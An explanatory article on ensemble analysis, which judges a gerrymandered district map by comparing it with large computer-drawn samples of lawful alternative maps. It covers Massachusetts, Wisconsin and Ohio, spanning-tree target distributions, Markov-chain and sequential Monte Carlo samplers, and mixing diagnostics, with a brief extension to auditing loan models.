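# Auditing political and algorithmic decisions against samples of neutral alternatives

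## Judging a decision by the alternatives that were open

Ensemble analysis (or outlier analysis) is a way of judging an electoral map by comparing it with many other maps that the same rules would have allowed. Mathematicians and political scientists in the United States developed it to produce evidence about gerrymandering, the drawing of district lines to favour a party or a group of voters. In principle, the method can be applied to any decision that had many lawful alternatives, including the choice of a computer model to decide who gets a loan or a job interview.

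### Districts, packing and cracking

American voters elect all 435 members of the House of Representatives and most state legislators from districts with one seat each. The candidate with the most votes in a district wins its seat. Map-drawers build districts mainly out of precincts, the small areas in which officials run elections and report results, usually with a few hundred to a few thousand residents each. A plan, or map, assigns every precinct in a state to a district. The mathematician Moon Duchin (2021) lists the usual rules in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the book *Political Geometry*. Districts must have nearly equal populations, and depending on the state they should also be connected, have a reasonable shape ("compactness") and keep counties and cities whole. Many of these rules are vague and some conflict, so map-drawers have a great deal of discretion, and in many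 states the map-drawer is a party that stands to gain seats.

Gerrymanders rely mainly on two techniques, packing and cracking. Packing puts far more of a party's voters into one district than the party needs to win there, which wastes the surplus. Cracking spreads the party's voters over several districts so that they fall short of a majority in each. Suppose there are five districts of 100 voters each, and 200 of the 500 voters support party B. If B drew the lines and could place each voter freely, it would put 51 supporters into each of three districts and the other 47 into the two it would lose, winning three of the five seats with 40% of the vote. B's opponents could pack 90 of its supporters into one district and crack the remaining 110 across the other four, which would leave B with one seat. They could also put 40 into each district, which would leave B with none.

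Shape is a poor guide to whether a map is gerrymandered, though people tend to look for gerrymanders by eye. The word comes from an 1812 cartoon of a salamander-shaped Massachusetts state senate district, which Governor Elbridge Gerry's party had drawn for its own benefit. In 2018, after Pennsylvania's highest court threw out a map notorious for its contorted districts, Republican legislative leaders proposed a replacement with compact ones. Duchin applied both maps to the votes from the 2016 Senate race, which the two parties had split almost evenly, and found Democratic majorities in four of the 18 districts under each map.

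### Why votes and seats come apart

The other popular sign of a gerrymander, a gap between a party's share of the vote and its share of the seats, is no more reliable than shape. *Gerrymandering Metrics* (Duchin, 2018) describes an imaginary state in which every household has three Republicans and two Democrats. Every precinct splits 60–40, and so does every district built from precincts, so Republicans win all the seats under every possible plan. Democrats get 40% of the vote and no seats, even though nobody has cheated them.

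The number of seats a party can expect from a given share of the vote depends on political geography, meaning where each party's voters live. Duchin's *Introduction* demonstrates this on a grid of 36 cells, divided into six districts of six cells each. One party holds 12 of the cells, which gives it a third of the vote. There are 451,206 ways to draw the districts, and averaged over all of them, the party wins 0.55 seats in the worst of four layouts of its cells and 2.16 in the best.

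Massachusetts resembles the imaginary state. No Republican has won a House seat there since 1994, although Republican candidates for president and senator often take between 30% and 40% of the vote. In 2025 President Trump cited the fact that Democrats held all nine of the state's seats as a wrong that entitled Republicans in other states to respond, according to WBUR's *The Trump administration suggested Mass. is gerrymandered. Is that true?* (2025).

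Duchin, Gladkova and colleagues (2019), in *Locating the Representational Baseline*, had already examined the complaint, using 13 presidential and Senate elections between 2000 and 2016. They ranked the state's 351 towns by Republican margin per resident, then added towns to a collection from the top of the list until it no longer had a Republican majority. If the collection still had fewer people than a district requires, no Republican district was possible, even one made of towns that don't touch. In 2000, George W. Bush took 35.2% of the two-party vote but carried only 31 towns. The largest collection of towns with a Bush majority had 426,304 residents, fewer than the roughly 705,000 needed for a district. In five of the 13 elections, no Republican district was possible.

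The proof covers only those five elections. Trump's share in 2016 was 35.3%, almost the same as Bush's, but the variance of the Republican share from town to town had more than doubled. On that vote, a mapmaker could have grouped whole towns into two Trump districts, ignoring the requirement that districts be connected. William Brownsberger, the state senator who co-led the last redrawing, overstates the case when he calls a Republican district impossible. WBUR noted that *New York Times* reporters drew one on the 2024 vote by snaking it along the Connecticut and Rhode Island borders, and Rasmussen Reports published a hypothetical map with two districts that Trump carried by less than a percentage point each. The *Times* reporters also found that a district made up of the 780,000 people living nearest to any given resident of the state always voted for Kamala Harris, so a mapmaker would have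 to look for a Republican seat deliberately.

Whether an outcome is "normal for the state" also depends on which votes one uses. Gonatas (2021), in *Asymmetry in Political Geography and Compactness in Districting*, pooled several Massachusetts elections from 2012 to 2018, including two races for governor that the Republican won, and the simulated maps yielded about 1.8 Republican seats. This is one analyst's simulation, and voters who like a Republican governor may still want a Democrat in Congress.

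### The method in four steps

If neither the shape of the districts nor a disproportion between votes and seats is enough to judge a plan, the remaining option is to compare it with other plans for the same state and voters. This takes four steps.

1. Write down the rules that an acceptable plan must meet, leaving out the motive under test. These are the neutral criteria, and all the plans that meet them make up the reference set.
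2. Have a computer draw a sample of plans from the reference set. The sample is the ensemble.
3. Compute the same score for every plan, for example the number of seats a party would win if people voted as they did in some past election.
4. Locate the enacted plan among the scores. If its score is more extreme than nearly all the others, it is an outlier.

In Duke University's *Ensembles and Outliers*, Andrew Chin, Greg Herschlag and Jonathan Mattingly insist on separating three steps, which are choosing the criteria, generating the maps and using the finished ensemble. A critic may then reject one team's criteria and still accept the reasoning that follows from better ones.

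A state of nine cells is small enough to work through completely. Each cell holds the same number of voters, and party A holds the left two columns:

```
A A B
A A B
A A B
```

Under the neutral criteria, a plan must have three districts of three cells each, and the cells in each district must connect along their edges. Exactly ten plans meet these criteria. One has three horizontal rows, and another has three vertical columns. The other eight have a straight district along one of the grid's four sides and two L-shaped districts filling the rest, which can be arranged in two ways for each side. A plan's score is the number of districts in which A holds at least two cells.

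| Plan | Number of such plans | Seats for A |
|---|---|---|
| Three horizontal rows | 1 | 3 |
| Three vertical columns | 1 | 2 |
| Straight district on the left or right side, two L-shapes | 4 | 2 |
| Straight district on the top or bottom side, two L-shapes | 4 | 2 |

Party B can win a district only if the district contains at least two of B's three cells. The horizontal rows are the only plan that puts each of those cells in a different district, a pure case of cracking, and A wins all three seats. Under the other nine plans A wins two seats, which happens to match its two thirds of the vote. If the legislature had enacted the rows, it would therefore have chosen the outlier among the ten plans.

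Nobody can make such a table for a real state. *Asymptotics of Redistricting the n × n Grid* (Donnay and Kahle, 2023) gives the number of plans for square grids with as many districts as rows: 10 for the 3×3 grid, 117 for the 4×4, and more than 706 trillion for the 9×9. Ohio has over 365,000 census blocks. The second step is therefore needed, and sampling algorithms carry it out.

Wisconsin provides a full-scale example of the four steps. In work that Duchin summarises, Herschlag, Mattingly and their colleague Robert Ravier generated 19,184 plans for the 99 seats of the State Assembly and scored each with the votes of 2012. Republicans won between 49 and 61 seats in these plans, most often 55. Under the plan that the legislature had passed, they won 60, a result more extreme than 99.5% of the alternatives. Anyone who compared the enacted plan with an even split would also have blamed the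 mapmakers for the part of the Republican advantage that came from the state's rules and political geography, since 55 seats is already a majority. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2022) made the same kind of comparison for the whole House of Representatives in *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition*. They found gerrymandering in many states, but most of its partisan effect cancelled out in the national total.

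The comparison also helps define packing and cracking. Almost any district in the middle of a large city might be 85% Democratic, so that share alone doesn't show that a district is packed. Duchin, Clelland and colleagues (2019) therefore define both terms against the ensemble in *Amicus Brief of Mathematicians, Law Professors, and Students*, which they submitted to the Supreme Court as outsiders to the case. In a packed district, the disfavoured party's share of voters is well above both 50% and the normal range for such a district. In a cracked district, that share is below 50% where most of the ensemble is above 50%.

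### Intent and effect

The official who drew the three rows in the nine-cell example might deny any interest in party. The denial would be believable, since many people would draw straight strips first on a square, and perhaps the roads run east to west. The plan is also as compact as its rivals, because each of the ten plans separates exactly six pairs of neighbouring cells. If the state required districts to be straight strips, the reference set would shrink to two plans, the rows and the columns. A would win three seats under one and two under the other, so the official's plan would no longer be an outlier, even though the map had not changed.

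Everyday talk of gerrymandering doesn't distinguish a plan's effect, which is the difference it makes to the result compared with the alternatives, from its intent, which is what the people who drew it were trying to do. Ensemble analysis measures effect. It provides evidence about intent only indirectly, by ruling out innocent explanations. If thousands of maps drawn under the stated rules almost never produce the enacted plan's result, then those rules and the state's political geography do not explain it. The result could still have an innocent explanation that nobody wrote into the criteria. How rare a result must be to rule out chance is a separate statistical question, and a result that occurs in one plan in ten is not very rare.

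Officials sometimes state their intent openly. David Lewis, the Republican who led North Carolina's redistricting, said that the 2016 plan aimed to elect ten Republicans and three Democrats because he did not think a map with 11 Republicans and two Democrats was possible. The election produced that result. Duchin, Clelland and colleagues argue that even without this admission, a court could have inferred the intent from how extreme the districts were, "absent plausible justification by permissible principles". The inference depends heavily on that proviso, as the three rows show.

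Mapmakers can also fail to get the result they intend. Lopez (2026), in *Republicans tried to gerrymander their way out of big congressional losses*, reported that Republicans redrew several states' congressional maps before the 2026 midterm elections, openly in order to gain seats, and that Democrats won several of the redrawn districts in November. Mapmakers and the analysts who score their maps both work from past votes, so a plan can be a clear outlier on those votes and still disappoint the mapmakers on election day. In Massachusetts, Democrats hold all nine seats, but the comparison with neutral maps attributes little of that result to the district lines. The plan's passage also supports this, since 23 of the 29 Republicans in the state House voted for it in 2021 and a Republican governor signed it.

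A bank that uses a statistical model to decide on loans can face the same kind of suspicion. Suppose the model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. This disparity, or difference in outcomes between groups, may come from differences in income and debt that any competent model would pick up, just as nine Democratic seats follow from where Massachusetts voters live. Or it may come from the bank's choice of one model over others that were just as accurate. The percentages are the same in either case, so telling the cases apart requires knowing what disparities other models produce when they predict repayment about as well. The same is true of a model that ranks job applicants. The bank's motives would remain a separate matter, though a claim under disparate-impact law need not depend on them, because that law concerns effects.

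## Turning districting rules into a set of neutral maps

According to *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition* (2025), the Constitution requires congressional districts to have equal populations, the Voting Rights Act protects racial minorities, and most states expect districts to be compact and to keep counties whole, if only by custom. States also add their own rules, which vary widely. Before analysts can sample plans under these rules, they have to decide how compact districts must be and whether a plan with shorter boundaries is better than one that splits fewer counties. They express these decisions as a target distribution, which specifies how often a sampler should draw each possible plan.

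Ohio is a hard case because its rules are unusually strict. In 2018 its voters added Article XIX to the state constitution. The article forbids the legislature from adopting, without bipartisan support, a congressional plan that "unduly favors or disfavors a political party or its incumbents". The Supreme Court of Ohio (2022) threw out the first plan after the 2020 census for unduly favouring Republicans and unduly splitting three counties. A redistricting commission adopted a replacement in March 2022, and the court rejected that one too, but only after the primary. The replacement was used in the 2022 and 2024 elections. Meanwhile the US Supreme Court vacated the second ruling and the Ohio court dismissed the case. In October 2025 the commission unanimously adopted a third plan. *Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* (Herschlag, Mattingly and Zhou, 2026) compared all three plans with ensembles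 built for the purpose.

### Limits and preferences

DeFord, Herschlag and Mattingly (2025), in *A Cycle Walk for Sampling Measures on Spanning Forests for Redistricting*, describe the usual way to turn districting rules into a probability distribution over plans. Each plan ξ receives a penalty J(ξ), usually a sum with one term for each criterion. The plan's probability is proportional to exp(−J(ξ)), so a plan whose penalty is 2.3 lower than another's is about ten times as probable.

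A hard constraint is a criterion with an infinite penalty, so a plan that breaks it has probability zero. The rule that districts be connected is normally a hard constraint. A soft constraint has a finite penalty, so it makes a plan less probable, for example because its districts are ragged, without excluding it. Some criteria are treated both ways, as when an analyst penalises small differences in population and forbids any above 2%.

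Article XIX of Ohio's constitution contains both yes-or-no rules and rules that need interpretation. Sixty-five of the state's 88 counties must stay whole, 18 may be divided between two districts, and five may be divided among three. Two districts may not share parts of more than one county, unless the county has over 400,000 people. But where a city has more people than a district, mapmakers need only "attempt to include a significant portion" of it in one district. Only Columbus is that large, and the constitution gives no figure for "significant".

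Herschlag and colleagues had to make choices even about the firm rules. They allowed at most two districts in any county, which is stricter than the constitution's text, because the state court had objected to dividing certain counties three ways. They merged the precincts within Cleveland and within Cincinnati so that no sampled plan could split either city, as the constitution requires. They did the same for Akron, Dayton and Toledo because all three official plans had kept those cities whole. They let district populations differ from the ideal of 786,630 by up to 2%, reasoning that a mapmaker could later equalize them by splitting a few precincts. The 2% tolerance is probably harmless. Tapp, Proebsting and Ramsay (2025), in *Parameter Effects in ReCom Ensembles*, halved the population tolerance in one set of ensembles and raised it by half in another, and none of their scores changed noticeably.

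A sampler that is never allowed to break the county rules tends to get stuck. County splits were therefore made improbable rather than impossible while the sampler ran, and every plan that broke a rule was discarded afterward. For one ensemble, fewer than one in a hundred of the plans checked were kept. Discarding the others doesn't change the relative probabilities of those that remain.

### The formula

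The Ohio study's target distribution is

π(ξ) ∝ exp(−J(ξ)) × τ(ξ₁) × τ(ξ₂) × … × τ(ξ₁₅)

Here π(ξ) is the probability of plan ξ, ∝ means "is proportional to", and ξ₁ to ξ₁₅ are the plan's 15 districts. The quantity τ (tau) is defined using a graph in which each precinct is a dot and lines join neighbouring precincts. A spanning tree of a district is a set of these lines that links all the district's dots without forming a loop. Each line has a weight, a tree's weight is the product of its lines' weights, and τ is the sum of the weights of all the district's spanning trees. If every line has weight 1, τ is the number of spanning trees.

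Compact districts have more trees. Suppose a grid of 16 cells is divided into four districts of four cells. In a square block, four lines form a ring, and removing any one of them leaves a tree, so the block has four trees. A straight strip of four cells has only one. A plan with four square districts scores 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 on this part of the formula, and a plan with four strips scores 1. If their penalties are equal, the plan with squares is 256 times as probable. In *Compact Redistricting Plans Have Many Spanning Trees*, Procaccia and Tucker-Foltz (2021) proved more generally that a plan's probability falls exponentially as the boundaries between its districts grow longer.

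The weights on the lines can favour some boundaries over others. If a county border runs through the middle of one of the square blocks, two of the block's four lines join cells in different counties. Giving those two lines a weight of 0.2, as one of the Ohio ensembles does, lowers the block's τ from 4 to 0.48 and makes any plan containing the block about an eighth as probable as before. Heavier weights on the lines inside a city make plans that keep the city together more probable.

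Weights alone did not keep Columbus together well enough, because the sampler can still cut a tree in the wrong place when dividing it into districts, even if the tree stays mostly inside the city. J therefore penalised the "ousted population", the residents of a city who live outside the district that contains the largest part of it.

Analysts don't give every lawful plan the same probability, though that might seem more neutral. DeFord, Duchin and Justin Solomon explain in *Recombination* (2019) that chaotic plans far outnumber regular ones, so drawing plans with equal probability would produce almost nothing but long, winding districts. Some preference for compactness is therefore unavoidable, and somebody has to choose its strength. *Generalized Sequential Monte Carlo Sampling for Redistricting Simulation* (2026) makes that choice explicit by raising the tree counts to an adjustable power,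 ρ. On the 16-cell grid, the squares are as probable as the strips when ρ is 0, 256 times as probable when it is 1, and 65,536 times as probable when it is 2. No districting law mentions spanning trees, and Herschlag and colleagues concede that Ohio's commission probably never considered them.

Writing such a formula down exposes these choices to criticism. A program that generates lawful maps without a stated distribution also favours some kinds of map over others, but its bias is unclear, as Chin, Herschlag and Mattingly point out in their Duke University essay. When the distribution is stated, an opposing expert can object to the weight on county lines and rerun the analysis with a different one. The three also think that courts and legislatures should help design the distribution, since it amounts to a redistricting policy.

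### Inferring criteria from the official maps

Ohio's mapmakers never stated their nonpartisan criteria in full, so Herschlag and colleagues inferred them. They drew a minimal ensemble of plans that obeyed the county rules, kept the five cities whole and protected Columbus, then compared its nonpartisan features with those of the official plans. The official plans were about as compact as the sampled ones but split at most eight cities and villages, while every sampled plan split at least ten. The mapmakers had apparently tried to keep cities and villages whole across the state, which the constitution does not require.

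Ohio's counties are divided into unincorporated units called townships. The 2021 and 2022 plans separated fewer people from the rest of their township than was typical of the ensemble, which suggests an effort to keep townships whole. The 2025 plan showed no sign of such an effort.

The study therefore added three ensembles. One matched the 2025 plan and another the two earlier plans. The third kept cities, villages and townships together better than any official plan had, partly because the state court had complained about excessive splitting.

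| Ensemble | Weight on lines inside cities and villages | Penalty on residents ousted from them | Weight on lines inside townships | Penalty on residents ousted from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (Columbus only) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuned to 2025 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuned to 2021 and 2022 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| High preservation | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

Matching an ensemble to the official plan on compactness and city splitting prevents the state from attributing a partisan difference to its policy on cities. The state could make that argument if the sampled plans split far fewer cities than the official plan. In Missouri, *Redistricting from the Bottom Up* (2026) similarly centres its preference for compactness on the enacted plan, which separates 631 pairs of neighbouring precincts.

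A party might split a city because of how its residents vote. Tuning an ensemble to the resulting number of splits would treat a partisan choice as neutral policy, which would tend to make the official plan look more ordinary than it is. The high-preservation ensemble offers some protection because it doesn't copy how the official plans treat cities. No one can recover every motive from a finished map, either. The analysis left out whether plans force two incumbents into the same district, for example, and the paper describes how to build evidence about policy from observed maps as an open question. The analysis also left out districts in which minority voters can elect their preferred candidates, because the US Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* had weakened the legal protection for such districts.

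### Three official plans and 104 from the public

Each ensemble contained 20,000 plans, which the authors scored with the votes from 31 statewide contests held between 2016 and 2026. In the 2018 race for governor, for example, Democrats took 47.92% of the two-party vote. With those votes, they usually win between five and eight of the 15 seats in the ensemble tuned to 2025, most often seven. The table compares the official plans with that ensemble. Its last column measures partisan symmetry, meaning whether each party would win the same number of seats with the same share of the vote. To calculate it, the authors shifted the votes evenly across all districts until one party had between 50% and 55% statewide, counted its seats, did the same for the other party, and averaged the difference in seats over the 31 contests.

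| Official plan | Democratic seats on the 2018 vote for governor | Sampled plans less symmetric than this one |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4 | 383 of 20,000 (1.9%) |
| 2022 | 5 | 16 of 20,000 (0.08%) |
| 2025 | 3 | 4 of 20,000 (0.02%) |

In the earlier Duke essay, Herschlag and Mattingly criticised symmetry as an ideal because a state's political geography need not be symmetric. Comparing each plan with an ensemble avoids that objection because it measures the plan against the asymmetry that is normal for Ohio. The sampled plans gave Democrats fewer seats on average than their vote share would imply, so the official plans deepened an existing disadvantage.

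The two most Democratic districts in each official plan were more Democratic than their counterparts in 90–95% of the sampled plans, depending on the election, which points to packing. The next three districts show cracking. In every contest before 2026, the third- to fifth-most Democratic districts of the 2025 plan held a larger share of the state's Republican voters than the same-ranked districts in over 99% of the sampled plans. On the 2020 presidential vote, the fifth-most Democratic district leans slightly Democratic in the median sampled plan but Republican in all three official plans. These three ranks fit the Ohio plans well enough to suggest they were chosen for that reason, so the statistic based on them deserves less weight than symmetry, which the Ohio court had already considered.

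Herschlag and colleagues think the third plan was meant to elect ten Republicans and five Democrats, but in November 2026 voters elected seven Republicans and eight Democrats under it. The researchers don't take this result as a sign that the plan is fair. Using their estimate of the 2026 vote for governor, of which Democrats won 54.20%, the plan produces ten Democratic seats, while the most common number in the ensemble is nine. The extra seat comes from a district where Republicans have a smaller margin under the plan than under most sampled plans, and the swing toward Democrats was large enough to win it for them. Using the Senate vote from the same day, of which Democrats won 52.64%, all three official plans produce eight Democratic seats, the most common number in the ensemble.

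In Ohio, unlike in most states, the ensemble can also be checked against plans from members of the public, because the state's commission published them. The comparison uses 104 of these plans, drawn by people involved in neither the official process nor the sampler. Some were extreme, including one that gives Republicans all 15 seats on the 2020 presidential vote and Democrats all 15 on the 2026 vote for governor. Taken together, though, the public plans resembled the ensemble. When each plan's districts are ranked from most Republican to most Democratic, the median vote shares of the two groups are close at most ranks, with the clearest exception at the second-most Democratic district.

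The public plans are reassuring mainly because the people who drew them presumably gave no thought to spanning trees, which suggests that the ensemble's typical results are not an artefact of the formula. But the public plans are not a second neutral sample, because only 24 were as compact as the plans in the ensemble, 23 broke the rule against two districts sharing several counties, and some appeared to have a partisan purpose.

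### How much the choice of criteria matters

None of the criteria in the Ohio ensembles refers to a party, but they could still favour one. Democrats are concentrated in cities, so a rule that keeps large cities whole can pack them into a few districts, and a legislature may write such a rule knowing this. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline built from a state's rules cannot reveal a bias in the rules themselves. In the nine-cell state, for example, requiring straight strips turned an outlier into one of two ordinary plans. Some states also write political aims into their rules. Colorado requires mapmakers to maximise the number of competitive districts, and Michigan requires partisan fairness, which Kenny and colleagues did not encode directly because it was unclear which measure of fairness to use.

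Drawing one ensemble with a rule and another without it shows how much the rule matters. Kenny and colleagues tested Ohio's special limits on splitting cities and counties by removing them while keeping a general cap on county splits. The enacted plan's measured Republican advantage grew by 0.25 seats. The ensemble drawn with the limits had therefore slightly understated the gerrymander, though the change was small compared with the ordinary variation among sampled plans.

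Wise and Rossiter, in *Are Redistricting No-Split Rules Neutral?*, used a different technique and also found "surprisingly small" effects from Ohio's rules on keeping cities and counties whole. They attribute this to how few of the state's seats are competitive enough to change hands when a boundary moves. Herschlag and colleagues likewise found that electoral outcomes changed little across their three tuned ensembles. The official plans remained outliers even against the high-preservation ensemble, so the commission could have kept more communities whole and favoured Republicans less.

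Ohio's results may be less sensitive to the choice of criteria than those of other states. Tapp and colleagues drew 315 ensembles covering the congressional and state legislative districts of seven states, varying one or two settings at a time. Setting the preference for whole counties to its highest level left the average number of Democratic congressional seats unchanged in Ohio, but added 0.55 of 28 seats in Florida and took away 0.34 of eight in Wisconsin. The effect nearly averaged out across all the states and chambers, but that average can hide a shift that matters in a dispute over a particular map. Herschlag and colleagues cite this study as evidence that outcomes change little with the criteria. Tapp and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the settings do affect partisan results and may introduce subtle biases.

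Other parts of the distribution can also change when the average does not. The same adjustment in Ohio reduced the average number of close congressional seats by 0.76. It also visibly shifted the range of vote shares normal for a close district, and experts rely on that range when they call a district cracked.

Some choices that change the results have no legal meaning. When Tapp and colleagues changed only how the algorithm picked pairs of districts to redraw and generated its random trees, Democrats lost an average of 0.17 seats in Ohio and 0.29 in Florida. The measure of compactness matters too. According to DeFord and colleagues, tree counts treat the boundary between city and country differently from the Polsby–Popper score, a standard measure that compares a district's area with its perimeter. This is probably because urban precincts are small, so a mile of boundary separates more pairs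 of neighbouring precincts in a city than in the countryside. Where the parties also divide between city and country, choosing one measure over the other for technical reasons could shift seats.

Racial constraints can matter more than any of these settings. In Alabama, Kenny and colleagues found that the enacted plan leaned Republican on average when compared with a baseline that included a racial constraint, and Democratic when that constraint was removed, although neither lean was statistically significant. Requiring two districts in which Black voters could elect their preferred candidates, as the plaintiffs in a lawsuit wanted, made the plan look more Republican.

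These choices matter more when the enacted plan is close to the baseline. On the 2018 vote for governor, Ohio's 2025 plan gives Democrats four fewer seats than the most common result in the ensemble, and no setting that these studies varied moved Ohio's average by as much as half a seat. In Florida, Kenny and colleagues put the Republican advantage from the enacted plan at just under two seats. The effect of the county setting alone is more than a quarter as large, although the two estimates come from studies that used different votes and samplers. If a plan is only half a seat from the baseline, experts on both sides can probably find defensible weights that support their case.

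## Drawing a sample of maps

Two experts can agree on a target distribution and still report different baselines if one of them draws a poor sample from it. They have to sample because there are too many plans to list. In Minnesota, for example, each state Senate district consists of two neighbouring House districts. DeFord, Duchin and Solomon report in *Recombination* that there are more than 6 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair the existing House districts. Mapmakers can also redraw the House districts, and *Recombination* gives 10¹⁰⁰ as a reasonable guess for the number of plans in that case.

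A formula like the one for Ohio gives only relative probabilities. Converting them into absolute probabilities would require summing over every plan. But comparing two plans is easy, and most samplers need only such comparisons.

A simple alternative is to pick a few precincts at random and grow districts around them until they fill the state, starting again whenever the leftover precincts cannot form a legal district. This produces varied maps, but they are not sampled from a stated target distribution.

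### Changing one precinct at a time

Most samplers are Markov chains, which are random walks in which each step depends only on the current plan. If a chain can get from any plan to any other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle, the share of time it spends at each plan approaches a fixed value, whatever the starting plan. These values make up the chain's stationary distribution, which the designer tries to match to the target distribution.

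The oldest chain in common use is the flip walk. At each step it picks a precinct on the border between two districts and reassigns it to the district on the other side. If that would disconnect a district or break another hard constraint, the program tries a different precinct. In the basic version, a plan's long-run probability is proportional to the number of reassignments available along its borders, and a small change makes all plans equally probable. A further adjustment, the Metropolis–Hastings rule, can make the chain sample from other distributions. In the rule's simplest form, the chain always accepts a move to a more probable plan, but accepts a move to a plan one tenth as probable only one time in ten.

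The flip walk therefore has a known target distribution and each step takes little computation, but it needs many steps. In the nine-cell state it cannot move, since reassigning one cell leaves one district with four cells and another with two. DeFord, Duchin and Solomon tested it on a grid of 100 × 100 cells, starting from ten vertical stripes. They gave one party either the top 40 rows or the left 40 columns. Turning the grid on its side converts one layout into the other, so a good sample should give the party the same range of seats in both. After a million flips, the party still almost always won four seats with the left columns and none with the top rows, because the chain had barely left the starting plan. Recombination, described below, produced a range of three to five seats for both layouts within 10,000 steps. In longer runs of the flip walk, a billion flips seemed to be enough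 for a 60 × 60 grid but not for a 70 × 70 one.

Flips also produce badly shaped districts. In Arkansas, a plan that began with under 20% of its census units on a district border soon had over 90% of them on one. For Tennessee and Kentucky, the three researchers ran the chain freely for 100,000 steps and then gradually imposed a preference for short borders. The districts first grew tendrils into one another, then pulled them back and ended close to where they had started. Flips are still useful for a kind of significance test that does not require the chain to mix.

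### Merging and re-splitting two districts

Recombination, or ReCom, changes many precincts at once:

1. Merge two neighbouring districts.
2. Draw a random spanning tree of the merged region.
3. Look for a line in the tree whose removal would leave two parts with nearly equal populations. If there is none, draw another tree.
4. Remove the line. The two parts are the new districts.

Suppose the nine-cell state starts with three horizontal rows and the program merges the top two. The merged block of six cells has 15 spanning trees. Three of them can be cut to give back the two rows, and three can be cut to give each of the two arrangements of L-shapes. In the other six, no single cut leaves three cells on each side. By repeating the procedure, the chain can reach all ten plans.

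When a state has only two districts, a plan's long-run probability is proportional to the product of the districts' tree counts times the number of neighbouring precinct pairs that the border separates. Nobody has found a formula for three or more districts. The chain comes close to the spanning-tree distribution, which is the previous section's formula with no penalties and equal weights on all lines, but details of the procedure affect the result. Every district in the nine-cell state has exactly one tree, so the spanning-tree distribution gives each plan a probability of one in ten. But if the program chooses which two touching districts to merge, with equal probability for each pair, the plan with three rows comes up only one time in 14, because it has two such pairs and each plan with L-shapes has three. The three-row plan is the gerrymander in that example, so this version would make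 it look rarer than it should. If the program instead picks two neighbouring cells in different districts and merges those districts, the probability returns to one in ten.

Cannon, Duchin and colleagues (2022), in *Spanning Tree Methods for Sampling Graph Partitions*, modified recombination so that its stationary distribution is exactly the spanning-tree distribution. Suppose the chain merges districts A and B and could re-split them into A′ and B′, with E pairs of neighbouring precincts across the new border. In the modified version, the chain accepts the new districts only with probability 1/E. If all precincts have equal populations, the probability of the move is

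c × [τ(A′) × τ(B′) × E ÷ τ(A∪B)] × 1/E = c × τ(A′) × τ(B′) ÷ τ(A∪B)

Here c is the chance of choosing that pair of districts, τ is again the number of spanning trees, and A∪B is the merged region. The square brackets contain the share of the region's trees that can be cut into A′ and B′, since each such tree consists of a tree for A′, a tree for B′ and one of the E lines between them. The old plan's own probability contains the factor τ(A) × τ(B). Multiplying that probability by the probability of the move gives an expression that stays the same when the old and new districts are swapped. In the long run, the chain therefore goes from the first plan to the second exactly as often as it goes back. This property, called reversibility, keeps the distribution steady.

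The reversible chain has a high rejection rate. It keeps the current plan and counts it again whenever the chosen districts don't touch, the tree has no suitable line to cut, or the program rejects the split. In a test on Pennsylvania's precincts, about one proposal in 2,300 changed the plan, compared with one in four for ordinary recombination. In a speed test on Virginia, one laptop core produced 49 new plans per second with the reversible chain and 4,509 with the ordinary one. Cannon and colleagues expect analysts to keep using the faster chain and to run the reversible one mainly as a benchmark.

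The Cycle Walk, which DeFord and colleagues introduced in 2025, offers another way to control the distribution. It stores a spanning tree for every district along with the plan, which makes the acceptance probabilities practical to compute. With probability κ (kappa), a step changes the tree inside one district and leaves the plan unchanged. Otherwise it changes the trees of two neighbouring districts together, which can move their border. In both cases the program adds lines to create a loop and then removes lines to break it. A Metropolis–Hastings rule directs the chain toward a chosen distribution. Each step should take little computation because it doesn't build a whole new tree, but it also changes the plan less than a full recombination does, so an analyst may need more steps between samples.

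### Building many plans in parallel

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) builds each plan from scratch instead of modifying an existing one. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Sampling Balanced and Compact Redistricting Plans*, McCartan and Imai (2020) start with thousands of blank maps. On each one, the program draws a spanning tree of the whole state and cuts off a part with the right population for one district. It repeats this on the remaining area until the map is full. At each stage, typically 5% to 30% of attempts satisfy the population limit.

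On its own, this procedure would favour some plans over others, so the program gives each partial map a weight that corrects the imbalance. For instance, a partial map whose new district has a long border gets a lower weight, because more trees could have produced that district. Before each new round, the program draws from the partial maps according to their weights, copying some several times and dropping others.

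Another correction accounts for the number of orders in which the program can build a plan's districts. In the nine-cell state, it can build the three rows in only four orders, since starting with the middle row would leave the rest disconnected. It can build each plan with L-shapes in all six orders. Without a correction, the plan with three rows would appear only two thirds as often as any plan with L-shapes.

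The target is the distribution from the previous section, with its penalty J and adjustable power ρ. McCartan and Imai proved that averages computed from the sample approach the correct values as the sample grows. The method needs no starting plan, and it works even if small changes can't lead from every plan to every other. Its main weakness is the copying, because two finished plans can share districts that the program drew before it copied their common ancestor. Tapp and colleagues cite earlier work that found a troubling amount of such repetition. Severe penalties in J make the problem worse, because then only a few maps carry much weight.

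### Has the sampler run long enough?

A Markov chain has mixed once its samples no longer depend on where it started. Nobody has proved a useful upper limit on how long this takes for maps of a real state, so analysts rely on indirect checks.

The most common check is to start several chains from different plans and compare the results. Tapp and colleagues did this for every set of districts in their seven-state study, running five recombination chains of 50 million steps for each and keeping every 2,500th plan. For each score, they measured the largest gap between the chains' cumulative distributions. This gap can range from 0 to 1, and a difference becomes visible at about 0.1. Chains for the same set of districts always differed by less than 0.026 on every score.

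A second check measures how closely each sampled plan resembles the one before it. If γ (gamma) is the correlation between the scores of successive plans, *n* plans contain roughly as much information as *n* × (1 − γ) ÷ (1 + γ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, 20,000 plans are equivalent to about 6,700 independent ones. The ordinary recombination ensembles had correlations of at most about 0.12. The reversible chain's highest correlations were much larger, even with a billion steps. On the score with the highest correlation, its 20,000 plans were equivalent to about 1,980 independent ones for Wisconsin's eight congressional districts and only 46 for the 150 districts of New York's lower house.

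McCartan and Imai recommend the statistic R̂ ("R-hat"), which compares the variation between separate runs with the variation inside each run. They treat values up to 1.05 as a sign of convergence. Tapp and colleagues show that this threshold is lenient. If the seat count has a standard deviation of one, two ensembles could differ by about 0.3 seats on average and still pass, which is a large gap when the dispute is over half a seat.

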